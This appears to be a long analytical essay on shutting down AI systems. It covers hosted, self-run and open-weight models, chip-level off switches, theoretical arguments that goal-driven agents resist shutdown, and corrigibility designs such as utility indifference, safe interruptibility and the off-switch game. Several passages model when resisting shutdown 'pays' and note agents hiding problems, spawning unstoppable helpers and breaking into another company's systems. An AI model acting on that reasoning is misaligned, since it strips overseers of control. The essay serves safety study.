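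That last scenario is the only one of the six in which the stop fails because of resistance. The scenarios are illustrations and don't show how common each failure is, but they suggest that the operator of a limited system should spend more effort on speed, access and aftermath than on outwitting the system. A good map helps with all three, but people still have to decide to use it.

### Where the model runs

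With a hosted model, the provider and the customer each control part of what a shutdown has to reach. The provider can end the instances and lock away the weights, but it usually cannot reach the customer's scheduler or bank account. The customer cannot end the provider's instances but can revoke credentials and clear queues, which is often enough for the customer because a model with no program attached to it can only produce output.

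When a provider withdraws a model, its customers' work can stop abruptly. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, any agent that relied on them would have lost its model, even in the middle of a task. Some programs switch automatically to another model when the first stops responding. This keeps the service running, but it means that cutting off one model may not stop the agent, so the map has to include any substitutes.

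A company that runs a model on its own machines controls nearly everything, including the power supply, but it has to find every copy of the weights, which may be in backups, on test machines or on an engineer's laptop. If its staff are unavailable or have lost access, no outside provider can shut down the instances, so at least two people should be able to do it.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, however weak it is. Each download is a complete copy that works without contacting the developer, and its owner can copy it again without telling anyone. Removing the file from a website prevents new downloads from that site but does not affect existing copies.

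An expiry date would not solve this, because the program that loads the weights would have to check the date, and the owner can edit that program. The owner could also get around a model trained to refuse all requests after a certain day. The model gets the date only from its input, which the owner controls, and the owner can train it further to remove the refusal. A government could ban possession of the weights, but it would still have to find everyone who has a copy. A hosted model has the same problem if someone steals its weights.

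Even so, people can stop a particular agent built on an open-weight model. It may need an email account, a payment service or a rented server, and the companies that provide these can cut it off, much as Hugging Face ended the July intrusion from its own side. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the NCSC advises making an agent's activity on other people's systems as easy as possible to trace to its operator. This would help the victim of an accident reach someone who can end the running instances, but it would do little about an operator who wants to stay hidden.

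### Switches in chips and data centres

Another approach is to control the computers that models run on. Axios reports that companies are experimenting with layers of defences that stop rogue agents and shut down the resources they need. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes a similar ability on a much larger scale. The paper is a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to lead to human extinction by default. Its "Off Switch" would be the technical, legal and institutional means of halting the most advanced AI work worldwide. Using it would begin a "Halt", a global moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced systems until researchers have good reason to think it safe to resume.

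This is a far larger undertaking than stopping one system. The case for it does not depend entirely on Barnett and Scher's forecast. They argue that people who disagree about whether a halt is needed should still want the world to be able to carry one out. They say the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work would also help against terrorism and other security threats.

Chips are a plausible place to apply such a control. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find and count than copies of a file. A government could order a data centre to cut power to the chips, or manufacturers could build chips that work only with a valid digital licence, so that withholding the next licence would stop them. Perez lists hardware enforcement as a possible way to stop an AI system and cites James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025)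 as an example.

A data centre may serve many customers, and cutting its power would stop all their work, whether or not it had reached a safe state. A licence could be more selective, but it would not affect chips already sold without the feature. The weights would also survive in storage, so someone could load them onto other chips. Payments and messages the system had already sent would continue, like the manufacturer's £8,000.

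The switch would also be a target for attackers. Perez describes Triton, malware that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Its makers had built it to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state. Anyone who gained control of a switch built into the world's AI chips could disable a great many computers or prevent a necessary shutdown.

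Barnett and Scher acknowledge that their plan is incomplete and would be difficult to implement. Their agenda lists about 400 research questions across all its scenarios. Those still open include which computers governments would need to monitor after a halt, and how to tell whether someone was using known computers to break the halt. They rate the plan's risk of loss of control, misuse and war as low, and its risk of locking in bad political conditions as medium. These ratings come from people who favour the plan, and apply only if governments manage to put it in place.

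These switches are much less useful for systems of limited capability. Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card can run fairly strong models, so a control on large data centres would miss many of the models people use. Extending the control to every capable graphics card would mean supervising millions of ordinary computers to stop systems that their owners can usually switch off already. A chip-level switch makes more sense for the few systems that need thousands of chips to run, provided governments build it before anyone needs it and the weights have not already spread.

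## Working out whether a system has reason to resist shutdown

A list of everything a shutdown has to reach is reliable only if the system does nothing to evade the shutdown. Whether a system would try depends partly on whether it has a reason to, and many theorists think almost any goal would give it one.

### The argument from instrumental convergence

The best-known version of the argument concerns a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2008), a computer scientist, argued that such a robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions. He later summarized his reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): a robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play any once it is off, so it should try to stay on.

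*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a robot that ranks possible futures by the chess it would play in them. Its goal gives no weight to the safety of anyone who tries to unplug it. A future in which someone has unplugged it contains no chess and ranks very low, so a robot that always picks the action with the best expected result will act to stay plugged in.

Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, makes the same point about a robot that fetches coffee. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes him as saying that a sufficiently intelligent machine would understand that it would fail at its task if someone switched it off too soon. He expects this of machines with "more or less any definite objective". Conitzer thinks the "more or less" matters, because a machine whose goal was its own shutdown would be an exception.

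The argument requires only that machines act as if they know and want things, not that they feel fear. Thornley (2024) says in *The shutdown problem* that readers who object to saying that machines "know" and "want" things can treat these words as shorthand. For example, MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, acts as if it knows that rooks are worth more than knights.

Thorstad sets the argument out in three steps: staying on is useful, so agents will pursue it, so they will avoid shutdown. With its unstated assumptions added, it has six:

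1. The system has a goal and chooses the actions that best serve it.
2. For most goals, and in most situations, the system will achieve more if it stays on than if someone shuts it down.
3. Preventing its own shutdown would therefore serve the system's goal.
4. The system can recognise that a shutdown may be coming and can do something to make it less likely.
5. Doing so costs the system less than it can expect to gain.
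6. The system will therefore try to prevent its shutdown.

The usual form of the general claim comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2012 that certain means improve the chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions that inference. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. Premise 3 can therefore be true of a system even when the conclusion is false.

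### A motive without the means

Capability enters at premises 4 and 5, and a small model shows how. Suppose that a finished task is worth 1 to the system and an unfinished one is worth nothing. The probability that someone will shut the system down before it finishes is *s*. The system can try to prevent this at a cost *c*, perhaps in time taken from the task, and the attempt works with probability *q*. If the system makes no attempt, it can expect

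1 − *s*

If it does make one, it loses the task only when a shutdown was coming and the attempt fails, so it can expect

1 − *s* × (1 − *q*) − *c*

The attempt therefore pays only if

*s* × *q* > *c*

If there is an even chance of shutdown (*s* = 0.5) and an attempt to resist uses up a tenth of the task's value (*c* = 0.1), the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success, *q*, exceeds 0.2. A system whose attempts work one time in ten can expect 0.45 of the task's value if it tries and 0.5 if it doesn't. A system whose attempts work eight times in ten can expect 0.8 if it tries. Both have the same goal and would lose the same amount from a shutdown, but only the stronger one has reason to resist.

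Thornley is fairly confident that MuZero does not know that people could shut it down, and that it could not stop them if it knew. This makes it an extreme case with a *q* of zero, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people do. Thornley limits his argument to "powerful" agents, by which he means agents that can interfere with their own shutdown. Operators can give a system this power by accident. If the manufacturer's invoice-paying agent had credentials that also worked on its stop mechanism, its *q* could be high even if it planned badly.

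Operators can also make an attempt less attractive by watching for it. If they notice every failed attempt and always respond by shutting the system down, the system can expect *q* − *c* from trying, and with the same numbers *q* must exceed 0.6. This deterrent disappears if shutdown is certain anyway. The system then loses only *c* by trying, so *q* need only exceed 0.1.

A system also has more reason to resist shutdown when it has more work ahead of it. If a shutdown would prevent it from completing this task and the next 99, the stake is 100 instead of 1, and the attempt is worth making once *q* exceeds 0.002. An agent that spends months pursuing one long-term goal therefore has more reason to resist than an agent that its operators restart for each job, even if both use the same model.

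### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the system estimates *s*, *q* and *c* correctly. A weak system may overrate its chances and try to resist shutdown when a better-informed system would not. Such attempts will mostly fail, but they can still do damage, and they give the operator a useful warning.

Many systems do not calculate the expected results of their actions. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and nobody has shown that this amounts to such a calculation. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) try to cover these cases in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They consider decision-making procedures ranging from choosing the best action to choosing at random, with learned behaviour in between. They call a procedure retargetable if changing its goal can redirect its choices, and they show that this is enough to produce a tendency to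 stay on and keep options open.

Capability also matters. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the idea to video games and finds that more advanced learning methods produce more retargetable agents. These agents tend to leave the first room in *Montezuma's Revenge* and stay alive in *Pac-Man*, whatever their goals. A learner too weak to leave the first room will stay there whatever its goal is, so knowing its goal does little to help an operator predict what it will do.

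Resistance can also be a by-product of training. Conitzer describes game-playing agents that researchers trained to seek out unfamiliar situations. Death only sent the agents back to the start of the game, but they learned to avoid it because the start had become too familiar. He also suggests that a system trained to "always complete all objectives given" may put off a shutdown until it has finished its other work. Neither system needs to value staying on or to work out that resistance is useful.

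In systems of limited capability, habit seems a more likely source of resistance than calculation. It is also harder to predict from *s*, *q* and *c*, because a habit can persist even when it gains the system nothing. But a system that resists from habit is unlikely to adapt when the operator tries another way of stopping it.

### Agents with several goals

The model also gives the system a single goal, which is Thorstad's main complaint about the argument from instrumental convergence. An agent may care about finishing its task and also about human welfare or doing what people ask. Staying on may serve the first goal and conflict with the others. Getting from premise 3 to the conclusion requires knowing all the agent's goals and how it weighs them against each other.

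The model can include this objection. Let *k* be the value the system places on not defying its operators. An attempt then pays only if

*s* × *q* > *c* + *k*

If *k* is 5, no attempt to save a task worth 1 can pay, even if it is certain to work.

However, a larger stake can outweigh the same scruple. If a shutdown would make the system lose 100 tasks and *s* and *c* are unchanged, the system has reason to attempt resistance once *q* exceeds 0.102. Thornley raises this possibility when he warns that an aversion to resisting may be strong enough in training but too weak in use, where the system may find a far larger opportunity than any it met before. Thorstad's objection is reassuring only if the scruple grows with the stakes or is absolute.

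The objection is also weakest for narrow systems. Omohundro's robot is dangerous because it values nothing except chess, and a narrow system may likewise have been trained on a single score. Thorstad's view is more plausible for agents built on language models, which have been trained on a lot of human writing about what people value. But a model's ability to describe a value does not show how much that value affects its choices.

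*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends instrumental convergence against Thorstad but accepts that it has limits in predicting behaviour. The paper argues that it should predict best where agents have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Systems of limited capability have no such chance, so the argument is a poor guide to what they will do, even if it is sound. The argument does show that an operator should not assume that a harmless goal makes a system indifferent to being switched off.

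### Thornley's shutdown theorem

Thornley tries to avoid strong assumptions about goals. He imagines an agent with a shutdown button and three possible actions: leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. These actions affect only the probability that the button is pressed, so *c* is zero in the terms of the small model.

Under Thornley's First Theorem, an agent that meets six conditions will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed. If it prefers what happens when the button is pressed, it will reliably try to get the button pressed. He examines whether designers could avoid this result by building a useful agent that violates one of the conditions.

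| Condition, in plain words | Thornley's view of breaking it |
|---|---|
| Adding or removing other options does not change which of two options the agent prefers | Shows some promise, but earlier work found ways in which such agents fail to be stoppable |
| The agent thinks at least one step ahead | The agent would hardly be useful |
| The agent does not mind tampering with the button in itself, only what follows from it | A natural candidate, but at most part of a solution |
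| Moving probability between outcomes it likes equally makes no difference to the agent | Possible, but hard to see how it would help |
| If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C | Possible, but hard to see how it would help |
| The agent prefers a better chance of the outcome it prefers | The agent could barely act sensibly under uncertainty |

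The theorem is a problem only if agents often have a preference about the button. Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that useful agents usually will have one, provided they can compare any two outcomes. He imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with four. It prefers a long run with five facts to a long run with four, so it must also prefer the long run with five to the short run with three. By the same reasoning, each short run can tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, at most six can be ties. In the rest, the agent has a reason to want the button pressed or unpressed.

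An agent could escape this by having no preference between some outcomes, even when one of them improves slightly. Thornley proposes training agents to lack preferences between runs of different lengths. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an online essay on incomplete preferences, says it is easy to design a "not-very-smart" agent whose preferences have stable gaps of this kind, but hard to do so without limiting what the agent can do. That difficulty should matter somewhat less for systems whose capabilities are already limited.

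The Third Theorem again takes into account *c*, the amount an agent must give up to resist shutdown. Thornley's example is an agent patient enough to prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. If someone is going to shut it down at the second step, this agent will give up the 50 facts to prevent that and find the 101. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up. Designers could make agents impatient, but impatient agents are less useful because most worthwhile work pays off later. Raising *c* therefore helps only if operators can keep it above what the agent is willing to give up.

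These results apply to a limited range of situations. In an online discussion, also titled *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley tells a critic that the First Theorem covers only situations where the agent can influence nothing except the probability of shutdown. He agrees that people would not want an agent to keep that probability constant in every situation. The theorems also don't cover agents that cannot affect the button.

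### A request to stop as information

Thorstad accepts most of Thornley's conditions for the sake of argument, but says the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. In Thornley's setting, the agent compares running with not running before anyone has asked it to stop. An urgent request to stop from a person is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and a system that aims to avoid disaster will take that evidence into account.

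The effect can be large. Suppose the request leads the system to believe that there is a probability *r* that carrying on will cause harm of size *h*. Carrying on is then worth

1 − *r* × *h*

If the harm is 20 times as bad as finishing the task is good, a 0.05 probability of that harm cancels out the value of finishing. The system would then gain nothing by resisting, even if resistance had no drawbacks and was certain to work.

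Thorstad adds that an agent that respects people's wishes will treat tampering with the button after a request differently from tampering without one. Such an agent does not meet the third condition in Thornley's table, so the theorem does not apply to it. Thorstad gives his dog as an example of an agent that does not always do what he wants but is not a danger to his life.

But a request also makes the system more certain that a shutdown is coming, which gives it more reason to resist. If *s* rises from 0.5 to nearly 1 and the system gives no weight to harm, an attempt to resist becomes worthwhile once *q* exceeds about 0.1, rather than 0.2. So the objection depends on the system caring about the harm and believing that the person asking knows something it does not.

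The second of these can fail even if the system shares its operators' aims. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which a person and an AI assistant each have private information, and the assistant can do better by avoiding shutdown. Giving either of them more information can either increase or decrease how much the assistant defers to the person. A system that knows, or wrongly believes, that it has seen something its operator has missed may conclude that a shutdown request is a mistake.

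Routine stops are another difficulty, because Thorstad is writing about emphatic requests made when a catastrophe is near. An operator who halts an agent for maintenance gives it no evidence of danger, so *r* barely changes. Only the system's respect for people's wishes would then count against resisting, and Thornley doubts that anyone can yet train this reliably. A developer can reward an agent for leaving a button alone, but the agent may learn to avoid only the kinds of interference it met in training. The many other kinds include misleading arguments and promises, and there seems to be no simple rule for recognising them all.

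A comment on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* gives the example of an AI whose job is to make money for its owner. The AI persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such an AI. This does the job, but also gives the owner a reason never to switch the AI off. The commenter asks how anyone could tell whether this was legitimate work or a bribe.

Thorstad answers that developers need to train this specific aversion only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop, and he thinks someone should argue for that assumption directly. This seems a fair reply to people who predict catastrophe, but it helps an operator less, because the operator also needs an invoice-paying agent to stop promptly when no more than £8,000 is at risk. A good request that states its reasons should make a system that can understand it less likely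 to resist, but an operator should not rely on such a request as the only safeguard.

### Goals that fit the training

Another group of theorems concerns how many goals would lead a system to avoid shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues, starts from the fact that a system that has been shut down can only stay shut down. Suppose an agent must choose one of four states, one of which is shutdown, and remain in it forever. If the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 are assigned to the states at random, shutdown gets the highest reward only a quarter of the time, so staying on is the best choice in the other three quarters. Turner and colleagues prove a much more general result of this kind, but make no claim about when it might matter in practice.

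Thorstad has three objections. One is that a result about avoiding shutdown does not show that agents would pursue goals that disempower humanity. This matters less to an operator, who mainly needs the system to stop. Another is that the result depends too heavily on how the states are counted. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there. A sensible agent would presumably see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, but then the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

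His third objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has. If those goals favour shutdown, it does not matter that most rearrangements of them would not. Developers do not choose rewards at random, so we can infer little from the result about a trained system unless training leaves the relevant goals undetermined.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to show that a trained system has reason to resist shutdown. They consider only "training-compatible" goals, meaning goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. Several different goals can be training-compatible. For example, researchers trained an agent in the video game CoinRun to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level, so collecting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent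 ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on into states it never met in training. Training does not determine the rewards of those states, so any two of the rewards can be swapped and the goal will still fit the training. Suppose a goal gives 3 for shutdown, which the agent can collect once, and 1 for each visit to a room it can revisit. Later visits count for less, so that all the visits together count as two full ones. The room is then worth 2 in total, and the agent shuts down. After a swap, shutdown gives 1 and the room gives 3 per visit, or 6 in total, so the agent carries on.

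Every state the agent can revisit often enough allows a swap of this kind. If there are *n* such states, each goal that favours shutdown has at least *n* counterparts that do not, so the share of training-compatible goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown is at least

*n* / (*n* + 1)

With one such state the share is half, and with nine it is 90%.

To simplify the problem, Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal, and that this goal is a random choice from all those that fit the training. They assume that the agent cares a good deal about later rewards, that no reward is negative, and that the numbers of states and actions are finite. They also assume that the new situation never leads to a state the agent has met before.

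### How far training carries over

Thorstad rejects the assumption that every goal that fits a system's training is equally likely. He asks readers to imagine finding somebody's albino snake unattended. They could steal it, kill it, use it to frighten children or walk away. Most people have never been in this situation, but having several bad options does not make them much less likely to walk away, because they have learned general lessons about theft and cruelty. He argues that leading AI systems also learn general features of situations. A model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, and a model that has learned to honour some requests to stop will probably honour new ones.

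This is a strong objection to the figure of *n* / (*n* + 1), which is not a sound estimate of how often real systems will resist. Thorstad's other evidence is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. But this was a single conversation, and it shows only what the model wrote about an imaginary case. A model may still act against moral reasons that it can state. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, could probably have explained why breaking into another company's computers is wrong.

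*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests a reply to Thorstad that concerns much more capable systems. A system with bad goals might behave well only while it expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and stop when it detects that training is over. Good behaviour in training would then be no evidence of good goals. The argument is speculative, and it applies only to systems that can tell training from real use and plan accordingly. Few systems of limited capability are likely to do this consistently.

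Thorstad's objection is less convincing for weaker systems because it relies on how well leading models generalise. He points out that many of the known cases of a system learning the wrong goal come from very simple systems, and concludes that they provide little evidence about advanced ones. But someone who operates a simple system should take those cases seriously. The CoinRun agent had learned nothing general about coins, and a small model trained on a few stop commands may learn equally little about stopping. Part of Krakovna and Kramar's argument therefore still holds. Success in training does not establish what a system will do when its circumstances change, and it is even weaker evidence when the system's learning is less general.

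His point about requests has the same weakness. A system can treat a request as evidence of danger only if it understands the request, and Knight Capital's order router could not have understood a broker telling it to stop.

Greater capability therefore makes a system better at understanding why people want it to stop, and also better at preventing them from stopping it. If these abilities grew together, a system might usually become willing to stop before it became able to resist. But the abilities of current systems are very uneven, and nothing ensures that understanding comes first. An agent with wide permissions and good technical skills but a poor grasp of its operators' intentions could be more troublesome than a weaker or a more capable system.

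Nobody can yet read a system's goals reliably, so *k* and the weight the system gives to harm are largely guesses. An operator can estimate *q* with more confidence, because it depends heavily on which accounts, files and machines the system can reach, and the operator can check those directly. If a limited system's credentials do not work on its stop mechanism, and it has no way of getting others, *q* is close to zero and the system's motives hardly matter. The operator should repeat the check whenever someone gives the system a new tool or replaces the model with a stronger one.

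## Designing agents that accept shutdown

An operator who keeps a system's credentials away from its stop mechanism makes resistance futile, but leaves in place any reason the system has to resist. Several designs try to remove that reason. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, listed four things that a corrigible system must do:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
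2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, including in any new systems it creates and in later versions of itself.

Soares and colleagues say that it is straightforward to make a simple agent shut down at the press of a button. They think the difficulty begins when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, misleading its programmers or building another agent that has no button. This is mostly right about motives, but a weak agent can create an agent with no button by accident. If the manufacturer's invoice-paying agent starts a helper that nobody has connected to the stop mechanism, it reduces its operators' control even though it has no motive to do so.

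Soares and colleagues reject the obvious approach of penalising the agent for blocking the shutdown button or deceiving people, because the agent would still gain by finding interference that the penalty does not cover. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. They also think it unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist its creators but is unable to do so.

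Relying only on restricted access is risky, and more so as a system gets better at finding gaps in the restrictions. But a designer can both restrict access and remove the system's motive to resist shutdown.

### Compensating the agent for being stopped

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. The AI could respond by taking control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to being destroyed, so that it would have no reason to do so.

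Suppose an agent expects to score 10 on its normal task if nobody presses its shutdown button, and its designers give it a fixed score for shutting down properly when somebody does. If they set that score at 2, the agent loses 8 when someone presses the button, so it has reason to prevent the press. If they set it at 15, the agent gains 5, so it has reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. Only a score of 10 leaves it indifferent. Even then, if good luck raised its expected task score to 50, the agent would again have reason to resist shutdown.

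Utility indifference replaces the fixed score with compensation that changes with the agent's situation. For each action *a* the agent might take, let *N*(*a*) be what it can expect from its normal goal if nobody presses the button, and let *S*(*a*) be what it can expect from its shutdown goal if somebody does. After a press, the agent receives an extra

*f*(*a*) = *N*(*a*) − *S*(*a*)

Its expected total after a press is then *S*(*a*) + *f*(*a*), which equals *N*(*a*), exactly what it would have expected without one.

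Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down after a press, because the compensation is already settled by then and only the shutdown goal can affect its last choice. They also prove that it won't sacrifice any of its normal goal to make a press more or less likely.

Unfortunately, the agent won't make any sacrifice to keep the button working either. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that is writing control software for the heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose the project is worth 100 if the agent makes the machines obey the shutdown button, and 100.1 if it saves time by leaving this out. The shutdown goal gives 0 if the machines halt after a press and −1,000 if they keep running. If the agent leaves the feature out and someone presses the button, it gets

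−1,000 + (100.1 + 1,000) = 100.1

If the agent includes the feature, it gets 0 + (100 − 0) = 100. The compensation cancels the whole penalty for the runaway machines, so the agent leaves the feature out to save time. It fails the third and fourth requirements, and a larger penalty would not help because the compensation would grow with it.

The agent also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which leads it to arrange its own shutdown whenever it has bad luck. Suppose it will score 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it can expect 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, when the normal goal is worth 10. The agent then receives 10 as compensation after tails as well, so it can expect 10 from building the arm. If it could not reach the button, it might commit itself to doing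 something destructive after a setback so that people would press it.

Soares and colleagues think that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem, but that the machinery problem is harder because it comes from the compensation itself. Another version of Armstrong's method avoids the machinery problem, but the resulting agent acts on false beliefs and takes bad gambles. Soares and colleagues also warn that the shutdown goal is hard to write. An agent halfway through a construction project could endanger people if it gave up control of its machines at once, but part of the agent might keep running for days if it dismantled everything it had built.

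### Learning that leaves interruptions out

Some agents have no plan to avoid shutdown but can learn to avoid it from experience. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, the operator shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. An outdoor trip therefore earns 0.5 on average, ignoring travel time. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather have the outdoor boxes. A robot that learned in the same way and could disable its shutdown button might learn to do that instead.

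Orseau and Armstrong want an agent to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour. When someone presses a button, the agent follows separate instructions, such as to stop moving or step back from a cliff, and then returns to its own behaviour. The learning algorithm determines whether interruptions still bias what the agent learns.

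Two standard algorithms differ in one term. Both keep a running estimate of how good each action is in each situation, and after every step they move that estimate towards

reward + *γ* × (value of the next situation)

where *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning values the next situation by the best action available there. Sarsa values it by the action the agent actually takes next. If the operator forces the agent to stop, Sarsa includes the forced stop in its estimate and the situations that lead to interruptions come to look bad. Q-learning uses the best action whether or not the operator allowed it.

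In a small example from the paper, an agent can stay in one place and earn 0.9 each time, or earn 1 by moving to a second place, where it can earn another 1 unless the operator interrupts. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.5, always staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2 if there are no interruptions. If the operator interrupts at least half the visits to the second place, moving is worth less than 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account will therefore stay where nobody interrupts it, while one that ignores them will keep moving.

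Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and show that Sarsa can be made safely interruptible with a simple change. They extend the result to an ideal agent that no real computer could run, which learns to behave optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption.

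The proof for Q-learning requires a finite environment in which the agent can get from any situation to any other, and the agent must go on trying every action in every situation. An agent that the operator always stops at the same point can never find out what lies beyond it. Orseau and Armstrong therefore make the stop fail now and then, and less often over time. In one of their schedules, the stop works with a probability of

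1 − *c* / √*n*

where *n* is the number of times the agent has been in that situation and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1, the button works 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. This would be acceptable in a simulation, but hardly in a warehouse with people in it.

The guarantee also covers only what the agent learns from interruptions. The agent acts as if it will never be interrupted, so it has no reason to repair a broken button. Utility indifference has the same weakness. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have given the agent the right rewards.

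Many agents built on language models do not update their weights while in use, so they do not learn from being stopped. But if a developer trains a later version on records of past work and scores every interrupted job as a failure, the new version may learn to avoid whatever led operators to interrupt, for example by hiding problems from them. Leaving interrupted jobs out of the training data does not fully solve this, since Orseau and Armstrong warn that doing so can introduce its own bias.

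### Keeping the agent unsure of its goal

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the agent a positive reason to let people stop it. In the paper's model, a robot aims to do whatever is best for a particular person but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can carry out its plan without consulting the person, switch itself off (which has a value of 0), or propose the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

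If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the robot aims to do well by the person, who will allow a good plan and stop a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot strictly prefers to wait whenever it thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. When a person who knows something about the plan stops it, the robot gains evidence that the plan is bad, which it would not gain from a stop caused by lightning.

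People make mistakes, however, and the robot has to allow for them. Suppose the plan is worth 10 to the person with probability *p* and −20 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. If the robot acts at once, the person can expect

10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20

If the robot waits, the person will allow a good plan nine times in ten and a bad plan one time in ten, which gives

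0.9 × 10*p* − 0.1 × 20(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 2

Waiting is better than acting only while *p* is below 18/19, or about 95%. A robot that is 97% sure of its plan will go ahead without asking, because the expected payoff is 9.1 from acting and 8.67 from waiting. If *p* is below 2/11, or about 18%, the robot does best to switch itself off without asking.

The range in which the robot waits shrinks quickly as the person becomes less reliable:

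| Share of decisions the person gets wrong | Robot switches itself off if *p* is | Robot waits if *p* is | Robot acts without asking if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | Anything between 0% and 100% | 100% |
| 10% | Below 18% | 18% to 95% | Above 95% |
| 30% | Below 46% | 46% to 82% | Above 82% |
| 50% | Below 67% | Never | Above 67% |

The robot is indifferent at the extremes of a range. In the bottom row, the person's choices are no better than a coin toss, so the robot learns nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and should not let the child switch it off. The difficulty is that an agent that thinks its operator has poor judgement will reason in the same way.

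*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) generalises the model to any beliefs the robot may hold about its plan and any pattern of human error, such as a person who errs more often about good plans than bad ones. In the example above, if the person wrongly stops 30% of good plans and wrongly allows 10% of bad ones, the robot acts without asking once *p* exceeds 86%. If the two error rates are swapped, the threshold rises to 93%. A confident robot expects its plan to be good, so it is deterred from waiting mainly by the risk of a needless stop. Operators who often halt such an agent for drills or maintenance would have to make sure that it does not treat these stops as evidence of their bad judgement.

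Wängberg and colleagues add that people may be unable to process information fast enough, as when shares are traded in milliseconds. An agent trading for a firm like Knight Capital would gain little by waiting for a broker's judgment.

The 2017 model treats an unreliable person as someone who sometimes deliberately picks the worse option. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this artificial. In their version, the person first sends the robot a message about her preferences, and the robot uses it to estimate how much she values each option. In their example, which concerns the amount of butter in a risotto, the robot sees a list of comparisons, such as preferring 6.5 units of butter to 3.5. It then fits a statistical model that estimates how much she values every amount, with a margin of uncertainty. The person chooses reliably between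 options she values very differently and almost at random between options she values nearly equally, which is closer to how people make mistakes.

Benavoli and colleagues find that the person has no incentive to lie in her message. They again find that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. But the robot learns more about those preferences from each additional comparison, so the benefit of waiting tends to fall and the robot could become less deferential.

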